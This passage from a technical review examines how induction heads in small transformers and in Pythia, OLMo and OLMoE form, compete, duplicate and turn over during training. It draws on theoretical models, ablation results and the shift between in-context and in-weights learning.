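For a single head it is 1/*x*₀. Starting from 0.01, this gives:

| Heads sharing the first-layer factor | Escape time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 79 |
| 4 | 60 |
| 8 | 46 |

Sharing the first-layer factor *a* also changes what happens to the slower heads. Suppose one head's private factors all start at 0.010 and another's at 0.009. If their first-layer factors are also separate and start at the same values, the stronger head ends up supplying about 99.9% of the output, because it finishes learning and the error disappears just as the other head starts to speed up. If they share *a*, both heads always grow by the same percentage, so the weaker head's private factors stay at 90% of the stronger head's, and the two heads end up supplying 45% and 55% of the output.

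A shared first layer could therefore explain both the faster learning and the surviving duplicates. This fits the wiring Singh and colleagues found, in which one previous-token head can support several induction heads. The real network is probably somewhere between the two versions of the model, because some induction heads can use previous-token heads that others cannot.

The model's fit doesn't prove that it has the right cause, and it gets some details wrong. In the model, eight heads cut the wait before the phase change by more than half compared with one, but in the real network the change came only slightly later with a single head. Two equal heads save only about 40% as much time as eight in the model, but the pairs that Singh and colleagues trained were almost as fast as the full network. The calculation also assumes ordinary gradient descent. With Adam, extra heads may help the first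 layer much less than the model suggests.

### Three circuits competing for three layers

A head's chances of winning can also depend on weights outside its own circuit. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues found this in a transformer small enough to map the outcome for many initializations (*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, preprint, July 2026).

One theory uses an invariant manifold, a set of weight settings that a network never leaves during training if it starts inside. Each coordinate of the manifold measures how strongly the network performs one simple action, such as attending to the previous position or matching the current token against what an earlier head retrieved. For a two-layer transformer with one head per layer, the manifold has only 28 coordinates. The induction circuit uses three of them, one each for attending to the previous token,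 matching and copying.

Musat and colleagues also trained a network whose parameters could change only along these three coordinates and a fourth for memorised associations. It learned in much the same way as an unrestricted network, so these few coordinates seem to capture what matters, at least for this task.

The proof assumes that tokens are interchangeable, that their vectors are orthogonal, and that each head writes through fixed matrices into its own part of the residual stream. It shows that training that starts on the manifold stays there, but not that a network starting elsewhere will reach it. Experiments provide evidence for the latter, since the weights moved closer to the manifold during training.

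Musat and colleagues studied competition between circuits using a model with three layers of one head each and a task that requires finding an earlier token and copying the one after it. Any two layers can form an induction circuit, so there are three possible circuits. They varied the initial strength of two matching steps, one in the circuit through layers 1 and 2 and the other in the circuit through layers 2 and 3, and recorded which circuit won.

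| Winning circuit | Starting weights that seemed to favour it |
|---|---|
| Layers 2 and 3 | Strong matching in this circuit |
| Layers 1 and 3 | Stronger matching in the circuit through layers 1 and 2 |
| Layers 1 and 2 | Strong matching in this circuit and in the one through layers 2 and 3 |

Only the first row fits the simple guess that a circuit wins when its own parts start large. The winner also changed abruptly at some boundaries, so a slight change in the starting weights could make a different circuit win.

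Musat and colleagues attribute the pattern to what the circuits share. The circuits through layers 1 and 2 and through layers 1 and 3 both need a previous-token head in layer 1, so they can help each other, and the boundary between them is gradual. The circuit through layers 2 and 3 needs a previous-token head in layer 2, where the circuit through layers 1 and 2 needs an induction head. The circuit through layers 2 and 3 competes with both other circuits, and its boundaries with them are sharp. Strong matching in layers 2 and 3 may indirectly help the circuit through layers 1 and 2 by holding back the one through layers 1 and 3.

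In the few-shot network, every induction circuit uses the first layer for the previous-token step and the second layer for induction. A head's layer therefore determines which of the two roles it can take, so the circuits are less likely to exclude one another. This agrees with the shared-factor calculation and might explain why the duplicates remain.

The experiment also makes it less surprising that Head 1 emerges so early in the full network, despite learning slowly when trained alone. If weights outside a circuit can decide whether it wins, how fast a head learns alone won't reliably predict when it emerges in the full network. But Musat and colleagues varied only two starting weights in a model without parallel heads, so they did not test this explanation directly.

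### Heads that start almost alike

The heads in one layer have the same design and begin with small random differences. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) examines how long these differences take to matter. The paper first appeared in February 2026 and has since been published at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

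Yüksel and colleagues study transformers with a single attention layer, using a task where the next token depends on several groups of earlier positions, some more important than others. In the main experiment, three heads have to cover 12 positions in three groups. After 60 training steps, all three heads attended mainly to the most important group. By step 300 one head had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head had a group of its own. They call the early phase competitive and the later one cooperative. They observed the same sequence when they changed the optimizer, the size of the initial weights and the amount of data.

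In a simplified version of the task, they prove that heads with identical starts all learn the most important pattern and supply equal shares of the output. If the starts differ by a small amount ε, the heads follow this common path closely for at least

$$t=\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{2c}$$

where *c* depends on the task and the number of heads. Reducing the initial difference from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles the guaranteed time. Eventually one head may leave for the next pattern. Its values begin to change while it still attends partly to the old position, which adds an error to the output, and the remaining heads learn to cancel that error.

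Heads that start exactly equal stay the same as each other throughout training. When the researchers removed all differences between the heads' starting weights, the network learned only the first pattern.

According to this theory, duplicates remain where a task offers no second pattern to learn. The few-shot task nearly meets this condition in the second layer, because every induction head there can reduce the loss by finding and copying the correct label. But the theory assumes that the heads start out nearly equal, in which case they would contribute nearly equally after training. The induction heads in the few-shot network instead end up with very different strengths. Their random starting weights may already differ too much for the theory to apply.

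In the first layer of the few-shot network, some heads mainly support matching and others copying, which looks more like the cooperative phase. Singh and colleagues identified these roles at the end of training, so it isn't known whether all eight heads first learned the same thing and then took on different roles.

### When surplus heads do harm

Softmax produces a single winner more readily among the positions within a head than between heads. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (Varre, Rofin and Flammarion, March 2026 preprint) analyzes a simplified head that learns its attention scores and values together. It proves that the position whose value starts out most useful keeps its lead and ends up with all the attention, even when spreading the attention would solve the task equally well. Positions compete because their attention weights must sum to one.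 The outputs of parallel heads are added together, so one head can grow without forcing another to shrink.

However, each head must still attend to something, so a surplus head can be harmful. In *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, another March 2026 preprint, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová studied a single attention layer that must find the one token carrying a signal among tokens of pure noise. The signal varies between sequences, so different heads can specialise in different versions of it. The model averages the heads' outputs and has no value matrices to learn, which makes the training dynamics solvable when the tokens have very many dimensions.

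Here again, the heads behave alike at first. They quickly align with the average signal, if there is one, and start to specialise only after a wait that grows with the logarithm of the number of dimensions. In a simulation with two heads and 10,000 dimensions, they began to learn the average signal at about time 1 and to specialise at about time 10. The heads then learn the remaining directions one after another, starting with the one along which the signal varies most.

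Suppose one of two heads finds the right token and the other puts all its attention on a noise token. The average gives half its weight to each. In the paper's loss, which compares these weights with the ideal ones, the error is

$$\left(1-\tfrac12\right)^2+\left(\tfrac12\right)^2=\tfrac12$$

instead of zero. More training doesn't remove this kind of error if the signal can appear with either sign, because no softmax head can match both versions. Giving each head a fixed learned weight doesn't solve the problem either, since a head that is useless on one sequence may be needed on the next.

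The remedy is to change how attention is normalised. Softmax-1 adds a constant to the denominator, so a head's attention weights can sum to less than one and the head can contribute almost nothing. Sagitova and colleagues prove that, with suitable weights, the error under softmax-1 falls to zero as the signal becomes very strong. They also propose Bayes-softmax, which normalises all heads together so that a confident head can outweigh the rest. With one head for each possible signal, Bayes-softmax can reach the lowest error possible for any method.

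Surplus heads don't always add noise. Sagitova and colleagues note that redundant components become harmless in the limit in models of in-context regression, which predict a number from example pairs of inputs and outputs. So whether duplicates hurt depends on the task and how the network combines its heads.

In the few-shot network, each extra head that Singh and colleagues switched on lowered the loss. The form of the output may be part of the reason. A head that copies accurately but attends equally to both labels raises their logits by the same amount, which leaves the odds between them unchanged, so even a slight preference for the correct label helps. In the model of Sagitova and colleagues, by contrast, attention to the wrong token adds noise directly to the output.

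### Two similar induction heads in a language model

Induction heads that look like duplicates may still handle different data. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland et al., ICLR 2025) reports signs of this in a two-layer attention-only transformer trained on ordinary text and code. This transformer has eight heads in each layer, like the few-shot network.

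The local learning coefficient measures how precisely the weights must be set to keep the loss low. Imagine the region of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the current loss. The coefficient describes how quickly the volume of this region shrinks as the tolerance is halved:

$$\lambda=-\lim_{\varepsilon\to0}\log_2\frac{\mathrm{vol}(\varepsilon/2)}{\mathrm{vol}(\varepsilon)}$$

If the loss rises with the square of a single weight, λ is 1/2. If it rises with the fourth power, λ is 1/4, because the loss is flatter near its minimum and the weight needs less precision. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ.

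Wang and colleagues refined the measure so that they could vary the weights of one head while holding the rest of the network fixed, and could calculate the loss on a chosen kind of data, such as code. They estimated the coefficient by making small random changes to the weights, guided by the gradient, and averaging the rise in loss. The estimate assumes that the network is at a minimum of the loss, which is usually untrue during training. They trust the ranking of heads more than the exact values.

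The heads had similar curves early in training, but the curves later separated into groups that matched the functions other methods had identified for the heads. Heads that followed simple rules, including the induction heads, ended with lower values than heads that had memorised many common word sequences.

The two induction heads had almost the same value by the end of training, but one scored clearly higher on code. Ablating that head also did the most damage to repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters, while the other head mattered more for repetition in natural language. A test on mixed text could therefore make two heads look more interchangeable than they are.

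This progress measure comes from ordinary training, so it cannot show that code caused one head to specialise. Training the same model without code would test that. Heads have less opportunity to divide the work this way in the few-shot task, because all labels are about equally common, although some heads did seem better than others at copying particular labels.

### Predictions for the few-shot network

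None of the theories matches the setting of the ablation experiments, which combine two attention layers, eight heads in each, learned value matrices and a copying task:

| Theory | Layers and heads | Task | Untested prediction for the few-shot network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saxe and colleagues | Linear layers with preset gates | Translating between kinds of input and output | Larger initial weights should weaken the race and smooth the loss curve. |
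| Musat and colleagues | Two or three layers with one head each in the experiments on competition | Finding and copying a token | Changing weights outside Head 3's circuit could make another head win. |
| Yüksel and colleagues | One layer with several heads | Combining groups of earlier positions | Heads with more similar starting weights should stay alike for longer. |
| Sagitova and colleagues | One layer with several heads and no learned value matrices | Finding a signal among noise | If weak heads add noise, softmax-1 should lower the loss. |

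The predictions in the table are extrapolations from papers on other models. No published experiment appears to have tested them in the few-shot network.

Singh and colleagues could test the shared-factor explanation more directly by clamping the whole first layer and comparing training with one second-layer head to training with all eight. In the illustrative model, fixing the first-layer factor at its final value cuts the advantage of eight heads from more than 50 time units to about one. If eight heads kept most of their advantage in the real network, it would have to come from something else, such as the label vectors or the second layer itself.

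## How induction competes and shares parts with learning stored in the weights

In the 2024 few-shot task, the labels change from one sequence to the next, so the network has to use the context. With most training data, it can instead use what is stored in its weights, which researchers call in-weights learning (IWL). For example, a language model trained on text that often contains "Mrs Dursley" can predict "Dursley" after "Mrs" either by copying the name from earlier in the text or by using its weights alone. When both methods work, a network may form induction heads and later stop using them for induction.

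Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers of several sizes on data that could be solved either by in-context learning or by learning stored in the weights. In-context learning emerged and then disappeared, while the training loss kept falling. Earlier work had mostly assumed that in-context learning stays once it emerges. It is odd that the network learns to do in-context learning at all if it ends up using another strategy.

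In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) looked for the reason in a small model much like the 2024 model. "Coopetition" is a game theory term for cooperation between competitors.

### A task with two solutions

The network has as many layers and heads as the 2024 one, and each sequence still contains two labelled images and a query, but each class now has its own fixed label. Singh and colleagues flipped and rotated the Omniglot characters to get 12,984 classes and used 12,800 of them for training. Each class has 20 images, so the query and its match in the context can be different drawings of the same character.

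The network can solve every training sequence either by copying the label from the context or by recalling it from its weights. To find out which strategy it uses, the researchers built four test sets of sequences that never occur in training. In the examples below, the characters P, Q and R have the labels 7, 12 and 30 during training, so an ordinary sequence is "P 7 Q 12 P", and the answer is 7.

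| Test set | Example | Answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | P 0 Q 1 P | 0 | The labels are replaced by 0 and 1, so only the context helps. |
| IWL | Q 12 R 30 P | 7 | Neither P nor its label is in the context, so the network has to recall the label unaided. |
| CIWL | Q 7 R 30 P | 7 | The label is in the context, but next to the wrong character. |
| Flip | P 12 Q 7 P | 12 or 7 | Copying from the context gives 12, and recall gives 7. |

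Context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL) is a strategy that recalls the answer from the weights but needs the correct label in the context. A network using it passes the CIWL test and fails the IWL test, whereas one using pure recall would pass both. On the Flip set, the researchers count 12 as correct, so an accuracy of 1 means in-context learning and 0 means CIWL.

On every set except IWL, accuracy depends only on which of the two labels in the context scores higher, so guessing gives 50%. On the IWL set, the correct label must score higher than all 12,799 others, so guessing gives about 0.008%.

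### From copying to recall

After an initial plateau, induction heads form in the second layer, and in-context learning soon dominates. From about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, the network has both in-context learning and the strategy stored in its weights. Accuracy on the Flip set peaks early in this period, then falls to 0, passing 50% when the two strategies are balanced. By the end of training, accuracy on the CIWL set is 98.7%.

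Pure recall from the weights hardly develops. Even in a run 16 times as long, accuracy on the IWL set reached only 0.08%, though that is ten times chance. The training data don't require this kind of recall, because the correct label is always one of the two in the context.

The switch happened from every random start the researchers tried, though at slightly different times. It does depend on the data and architecture. With 1,600 classes instead of 12,800, in-context learning was weaker, and when each of those classes also had only five images, it never emerged. The two-layer network also needed learnable position vectors, perhaps because previous-token heads are otherwise hard to form. Adding MLPs gave similar results in the main setup. With five images per class, though, in-context learning in the model with MLPs faded and then came back, so the strategy a network uses late in training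 may still change.

### How the first layer changes the strategy

At the end of training, the second-layer heads attend from the query to the label that its class had in training, regardless of which image is now next to that label. They then copy the label to the output. Elhage and colleagues had called this kind of pattern a skip-trigram, because it links the label, the query and the output and skips whatever is between them. To confirm the copying, the researchers left only one second-layer head on at a time and set its attention to each of the two labels. The network's answers followed the attention almost perfectly.

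A single layer is enough for this. When Singh and colleagues trained a one-layer network on the same data, it learned CIWL just as well, without ever showing in-context learning. In the two-layer network, however, the second layer relies heavily on the first. The researchers removed the first layer's contribution to one part of the computation at a time and kept the rest intact:

| First-layer contribution removed | Accuracy on the CIWL set |
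|---|---|
| None | 98.7% |
| To the second layer's values | 59.3% |
| To the second layer's keys | 57.5% |
| To the second layer's queries | 95.4% |
| Directly to the output | 98.5% |

An induction circuit depends on the first layer for its keys, and in the 2024 network for its values too. The finished CIWL network seems to have kept this wiring from the circuit it used before, but some first-layer heads changed where they attend. While in-context learning dominates, these heads attend from each label to the image before it. Later they attend from each label to itself.

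The sequence "P 12 Q 7 P" from the Flip set shows why this changes the answer:

| Strategy | First-layer heads attend from each label to | Mark on 12 | Mark on 7 | Label copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | The image before it | "preceded by P" | "preceded by Q" | 12 |
| CIWL | Itself | "belongs to Q" | "belongs to P" | 7 |

In both cases, the second layer searches for a label marked with P and copies it. The marks in the last row are a conjecture. Singh and colleagues believe the first layer learns to turn each label into something like a typical image of its class, but they could not verify this directly.

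They tested the division of work between the layers by combining weights from different checkpoints of the same run. Replacing every checkpoint's second layer with the one from the end of training barely changed the network's behaviour after the initial plateau. The early checkpoints still learned from context, even though their second layer now came from a network that no longer did. In the opposite test, they fixed the first layer at one checkpoint and took the second layer from later ones. The network kept the strategy it had at the checkpoint that supplied the first layer.

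All the weights come from one run, so the two layers should use largely the same subspaces. Swapping the first layer also moves the label vectors, and swapping the second also moves the output matrix, so the swaps cannot separate the effects of these parts from those of the heads. The attention patterns are better evidence that the first-layer heads themselves change.

### Training with a borrowed second layer

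The swaps locate the change but don't explain why in-context learning appears at all. To study that, Singh and colleagues intervened in training, first by shuffling the labels between sequences so that the network had to use in-context learning. The 2024 task also did this, but the new data had 12,800 classes with 20 images each. On these "ICL-only" data, the network got stuck at a loss of about log 2, the same plateau as in 2024. On the original data, in-context learning had emerged quickly even though the network didn't need it.

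They then trained on the same ICL-only data but fixed the second layer and the output matrix at their values from the end of the original run, leaving only the input vectors and the first layer to be trained. The network now learned quickly, so weights that had ended up serving CIWL could be reused for induction.

But those weights had gone through a phase of in-context learning and might have kept something from it. To rule this out, the researchers trained another network only on sequences like those in the CIWL test, where induction is useless. They took its second layer and output matrix from various points in training and again trained the remaining weights on ICL-only data. Weights taken between 9.8 and 31.5 million sequences into training helped the network learn in context, but earlier and later ones did not. The late weights had presumably become too specialised in recall.

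The results fit the 2024 finding that more labels slow copying and more classes slow matching. On data with fixed labels, learning to recall can help the network develop both copying and matching, which the induction circuit can then use. This link between the two studies is an inference, since nobody has clamped matching and copying separately on the 2025 data.

In the original run, in-context learning was strong by about 3 million sequences, but a second layer trained on CIWL alone became useful only after nearly 10 million. So CIWL alone prepares the second layer too slowly to explain the early induction heads. The original data may prepare it faster because both strategies train it at once. The two runs used different data, so their timing need not match exactly.

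In another experiment, Singh and colleagues took checkpoints from the CIWL-only run and continued training them on the original data. In-context learning still appeared for a while from early checkpoints, but it never appeared from checkpoints where CIWL had fully formed. This could also explain the runs with few classes and few images, where the model may learn recall too soon.

However, the network can learn CIWL, its final strategy, without first learning induction. When the researchers prevented all first-layer heads from attending to the previous token throughout training, in-context learning never emerged, but CIWL formed on much the same schedule as in normal training.

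### A loss with two strategies

Singh and colleagues summarise these interactions in a small mathematical model. It extends the 2024 model with three multiplied vectors by adding a fourth vector and a second strategy:

$$\mathcal{L}=\Big(\|a^{*}\otimes b^{*}\otimes c^{*}-a\otimes b\otimes c\|^2+\mu\Big)\,\|d^{*}\otimes b^{*}\otimes c^{*}-d\otimes b\otimes c\|^2+\alpha\,\|a\otimes d\|^2$$

The starred vectors are again the targets, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next. The vector *a* represents the first layer that in-context learning needs, and *d* represents the first layer that CIWL needs. Both strategies share *b* and *c*, which represent the second layer. The loss multiplies the two strategies' errors, so completing either strategy lowers it. The constant μ leaves some loss if the network relies on in-context learning alone, and α penalises having both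 *a* and *d*.

It helps to replace each vector with a single number whose target is 1, a simplification that isn't in the paper. With the shared parts already learned (*b* = *c* = 1) and both constants at 0.1, as in the paper's simulation, the loss is:

| State | *a* | *d* | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither strategy | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| In-context learning | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| CIWL | 0 | 1 | 0 |

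When *d* is 0, the gradient pushing it up is 2.2 before *a* is learned and 0.2 afterwards, so in-context learning removes most of the pressure to learn recall. As *d* slowly grows, the penalty pushes *a* back towards 0. If μ is zero, in-context learning alone brings the loss to zero, and nothing pushes *d* up any more.

In the full simulation, *d* has 160 entries and the other vectors have 20 each, which makes CIWL the slower strategy. From some of the 12 random starts, the model never left its initial plateau, but in most of the other runs in-context learning formed first and then faded, as expected. The error of the CIWL strategy also rose briefly just as in-context learning was forming, which the researchers had not looked for. When they went back to the transformer's loss on the CIWL set, they found a similar bump.

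The researchers put the preference for CIWL and the competition into the model by hand, so the model can't explain where either comes from. But it predicts that in-context learning will stay if it forms first and can do the task as well as CIWL.

Induction is probably worse at this task because the images within each class vary. It has to match the query to whichever drawing is in the context, while recall compares the query with a fixed label. Singh and colleagues therefore made the matching image in the context identical to the query. All 20 images per class still occurred in training, so recall was no easier. In-context learning now persisted, and accuracy on the Flip set stayed close to 1.

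They repeated the test in the larger setup from 2023, a 12-layer transformer with MLPs and eight labelled images in the context, three of them from the query's class. With exact matches, in-context learning showed no sign of fading during the run. But even without exact matches, it had only begun to fade by the end of the run, because the change takes much longer in the larger model. The run is therefore too short to show that in-context learning would last indefinitely with exact matches.

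Almost any theory would predict this result, even one without shared parts or a competition term, because exact matches would favor induction. The experiments with borrowed layers are stronger evidence for shared parts.

### When recall comes first

Musat and colleagues found the opposite order in their two-layer network with one head per layer. There the network learned memorised associations first, and these delayed the induction circuit. In their task, a common token usually has the same partner, but sometimes a different one follows it. Rare tokens have no partner to memorise. If *r* is the share of rare tokens and *v* is the share of common tokens followed by an unusual partner, complete recall leaves the induction circuit with roughly this fraction of its gradient:

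$$r+(1-r)\,v$$

With 10% rare tokens and 20% unusual partners, recall gets a fraction 0.28 of sequences wrong, and only those sequences still train the induction circuit. Repetition increases the circuit's gradient, which is about *b* times as large when the relevant pair occurs *b* times in a long context.

The two studies can be reconciled by how hard recall is in each. In the model of Musat and colleagues, recall is easy because tokens are interchangeable and a single coordinate can store all the associations. The 2025 network must store 12,800 associations for varied drawings in a 64-dimensional stream, which is slow, and induction forms first. Its training data have no rare classes and no unusual labels, so both *r* and *v* are effectively zero. By the same formula, complete recall would leave induction with no gradient, which agrees with the finding that in-context learning does not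 emerge once CIWL has fully formed.

In-context learning and learning stored in the weights also conflict in larger networks. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*, trained 4-layer and 12-layer transformers on Omniglot sequences. The deeper ones were better at learning from context but somewhat worse at pure recall. Enlarging the image encoder's output from 64 to 512 numbers, before compressing it back to 64, almost eliminated in-context learning and greatly improved recall.

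Chen and colleagues attribute the conflict to the transformer encoding the query and the context in the same space. The final query vectors clustered by character in networks good at recall, while in networks good at in-context learning they separated according to the labels in the context. These are correlations, but they also built a modified architecture that encodes the query and the context separately, and it did well at both recall and in-context learning, so sharing can evidently hurt as well as help. Their training data also included sequences with no match in the context, so training rewarded pure recall, which it did not do for the 2025 network.

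Other theories of why in-context learning fades don't depend on a particular circuit. In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024), Nguyen and Reddy attribute the fading to regularization, the pressure during training to keep weights small or solutions simple. According to *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), networks balance a lower loss against a more complex solution, and so move from general rules to memorised ones. The paper reports the same fading in a one-layer transformer that never forms induction heads, so the switch in the first layer can't explain it in every network. An unreviewed preprint, *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026), treats the general solution as a simplified version of the memorised one, an early stage that the network passes through as it fits the training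 data more closely.

These theories are about why a network eventually switches to memorisation. The 2025 experiments show how one network makes the switch while keeping most of its second layer.

### Heads that only look like induction heads

On an ordinary sequence such as "P 7 Q 12 P", induction and recall both make a second-layer head attend to the 7, so the head's induction strength would be high before and after the switch. The two strategies lead to different labels only on the Flip set, where the heads' induction strength rose and then turned negative. A researcher who counted induction heads on ordinary sequences could find the same number throughout and miss that the network had stopped using them for in-context learning.

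Another difference from 2024 is that no second-layer head stands out as Head 3 did. On average, all eight put roughly 80% of their attention on the correct label. But two heads can behave quite differently on individual sequences, so they are less interchangeable than the average suggests.

Singh and colleagues tested how the heads interact by sharpening one head's attention, so that it concentrated more on its preferred label. When that was the only second-layer head left on, the network got better. With all eight heads on, sharpening one of them often made the network worse. The heads' contributions evidently don't just add up, and each head's imperfect attention may be adjusted to what the others do.

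A possible reason is superposition, in which a network stores more items than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. Eight heads with eight dimensions each have to handle 12,800 associations, so each association may be spread over several heads. The researchers call their evidence for this preliminary. It also comes from a different test than the 2024 result, in which switching on each additional head lowered the loss. Running the same knock-out and keep-one ablations on both networks would give a fairer comparison.

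The first layer shows a clear case of relearning. Heads 1, 4 and 7 supplied the previous-token step in the main run. When Singh and colleagues removed all three from checkpoints near the peak of in-context learning, accuracy on the ICL set fell to chance. They then retrained the network from the same starting weights with these heads off throughout. In-context learning still emerged, only slightly later, and took a little longer to fade.

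Ablating heads in checkpoints correctly identified the three that the trained network needed, but other heads could learn the job when those three were missing from the start of training. Singh and colleagues use this result to argue that in-context learning does not depend on a circuit already present in the starting weights. The run only rules out a dependence on those three heads, because the other five may have had favourable starting weights of their own.

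## Redundancy and turnover of induction heads in language models

The evidence for language models comes from ablating heads in saved checkpoints, not from training models without those heads. It can show what a checkpoint relies on, but not what the model would have learned without them. The main studies are also unreviewed preprints from 2026.

### Heads that come and go

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026), a preprint from June, tracks induction heads through the training of three language models. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers with about a billion parameters each. OLMoE 1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model with seven billion parameters, of which it uses about one billion for each token.

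Each test sequence has 256 tokens. A random token A appears once with another random token B after it, and A appears again later. An induction head should attend from the second A to B. The companion paper *Spectral Probe-Circuits* defines a head's induction selectivity as

$$s=\frac{\text{attention to B}}{1/(T-k)}$$

where *T* is the number of tokens and *k* is the number of target positions, in this case one. A head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 1, and Xu counts a head as part of the induction circuit if it scores at least 50. By this formula, a score of 50 means about a fifth of the head's attention, and no head could score above 255. Both papers report higher scores for other kinds of heads, however, so the calculation probably divides by the attention that the head actually gives to other positions. The scores are still useful for following a head over time, but they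 don't translate directly into a share of its attention.

Xu compared the heads that passed the threshold when the circuit first formed with those that passed it at the end of training. The overlap is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. Xu reports the overlaps and the final counts, from which the other numbers in this table follow:

| Model | Heads at formation | Heads at the end | In both | Overlap |
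|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.33 |
| OLMo 1B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.29 |

The similar overlaps hide a difference. OLMo only gained heads, while Pythia and OLMoE each lost three of their first five. With thresholds between 30 and 100, the overlap stayed between 0.2 and 0.5, so the result doesn't depend on the exact cutoff. Some of the changes in individual heads were also very large (L7H15 is head 15 in layer 7):

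| Model | Head | Selectivity at formation | Selectivity at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | L7H15 | 165 | 3 |
| OLMoE | L6H1 | 156 | 1 |
| OLMoE | L9H8 | 25 | 165 |
| Pythia | L5H7 | 164 | about 50 |
| Pythia | L4H4 | 172 | 182 |
| OLMo | L12H8 | 1 | 56 |

L7H15 and L6H1 were the two strongest induction heads in OLMoE's first published checkpoint, after 20 billion training tokens. By the end of training, after about 5 trillion tokens, neither attended to the right position much more than a head with uniform attention would. Olsson and colleagues' phase change may therefore mark when a model first becomes able to do induction, but not when the set of heads that do it stabilizes.

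Turnover isn't constant, though. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* followed a 124-million-parameter model whose training switched from one collection of web text to another. The same five heads passed the threshold before the switch and at the end of training. Training after the switch covered only about half a billion tokens, and both collections were English web text, so this is a much weaker test of stability than OLMoE's training on trillions of tokens.

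Xu also had only one training run of each model. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* found different sets of heads retrieving a code word from earlier in the text across six runs of a 51-million-parameter model with different random seeds. Another run of OLMoE would probably lose different heads, or perhaps fewer.

### Do faded heads still matter?

A head can stop attending like an induction head and still contribute to induction. To find out whether the faded heads did, Xu set the outputs of groups of heads to zero and measured how often the model still predicted B. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points:

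| Heads removed | At formation | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: three heads that fade | −10.2 | +0.3 |
| Pythia: final induction heads | not reported | −3.8 |
| OLMoE: heads that fade | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| OLMoE: heads that join late | −1.7 | −4.3 |

By the end of training, Pythia no longer depended on its faded heads, but OLMoE still did. Xu attributes the difference to what the heads did after fading. All three in Pythia became attention sinks, which put much of their attention on the first token regardless of the text. One faded head in OLMoE, L10H2, also became a sink, and removing it at the end of training reduced performance by only 0.3 points, no more than removing random heads from the same layer.

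L7H15 and L6H1 instead became duplicate-token heads, which attend from the current token to its earlier occurrence rather than to the token after it. Removing L6H1 alone at the end of training caused a 3.1-point drop. Another OLMoE head, L3H15, detected duplicates throughout training and never behaved like an induction head, so a count of induction heads would miss both it and L6H1. Yet removing L3H15 caused a 3.2-point drop, compared with an average of about 0.5 for random heads from its layer.

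Xu concludes that these heads changed roles within the circuit, because finding the earlier occurrence is a step in induction. But the minimal circuit needs no separate head for this, because the induction head does the matching itself. A duplicate-token head could help by passing on the position of the earlier copy, so that a later head can attend to the token after it. The ablations show that L6H1 and L3H15 are relevant, but not that they pass positions to a later head in this way. OLMoE is also the only one of the three models in which a faded head became a duplicate-token head.

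OLMoE's final accuracy on this test was only 4.80%, and removing either the faded heads or the late ones eliminated most of it. This looks more like the AND arrangement described earlier, in which the network needs both groups, than like redundancy, in which either group could make up for the loss of the other.

### A test the models mostly fail

Accuracy was low in all three final models, which makes these ablations hard to interpret. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* ran similar tests on the same models, removing either the three or four final induction heads or the eight or nine strongest previous-token heads:

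| Model | Intact | Without induction heads | Without previous-token heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.25% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.05% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 0.00% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

Removing the previous-token heads appears to abolish induction, as it should if they supply the induction heads' keys. But the test has only 2,000 sequences, so OLMo's 1.00% is 20 correct answers. Removing random heads raised that to 44, while removing either circuit could lower it by at most 20.

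The paper also gives identical random-control results for the induction and previous-token tests, although the two circuits differ in size and include heads in different layers. The previous-token test therefore seems to have no properly matched control. In OLMoE, removing random heads did nearly as much damage as removing the previous-token heads.

The strangest result came from a larger control in Pythia 1B, which removed 11 random heads, with the same number in each layer as a broader induction circuit. Removing one random set raised accuracy from 4.05% to 36.05%. Removing each of eight other random sets gave accuracies from 0.65% to 28.30%. The model can evidently copy B much more often than it normally does, but something in the intact network usually prevents it. Follow-up ablations did not identify the cause.

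Low accuracy also makes additive redundancy harder to find. In the 124-million-parameter model, which got 16.1% right, removing any one of three induction heads lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. In the few-shot network, removing a single second-layer head never lowered it by more than about two. This could reflect a difference between the tests rather than the heads, because additive redundancy requires heads to contribute more than a correct answer needs, and they don't in a model that is usually wrong.

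*Spectral Probe-Circuits* supports the induction ablations with a result on web text. At positions where the next token had already appeared, removing OLMoE's four induction heads reduced accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random heads from the same layers. However, a test that the intact model almost always passes is better for studying redundancy.

### Removing the five strongest induction heads

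Wang (2026) used such a test in the August preprint *The Communication Map of a Transformer*. The model reads 128 random tokens and then an exact copy of them. It can't predict the first block, but it can predict the second by induction. The gain from repetition is the drop in average loss from the first block to the second. In GPT-2 small, the average loss drops from 12.61 to 0.21 nats, a gain of 12.40.

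In each of six models, Wang selected the five heads that attended most strongly to the token after the earlier occurrence. He replaced the input-dependent part of their output with its average and measured how much of the gain disappeared. He then did the same for a larger set of heads, which he called a community.

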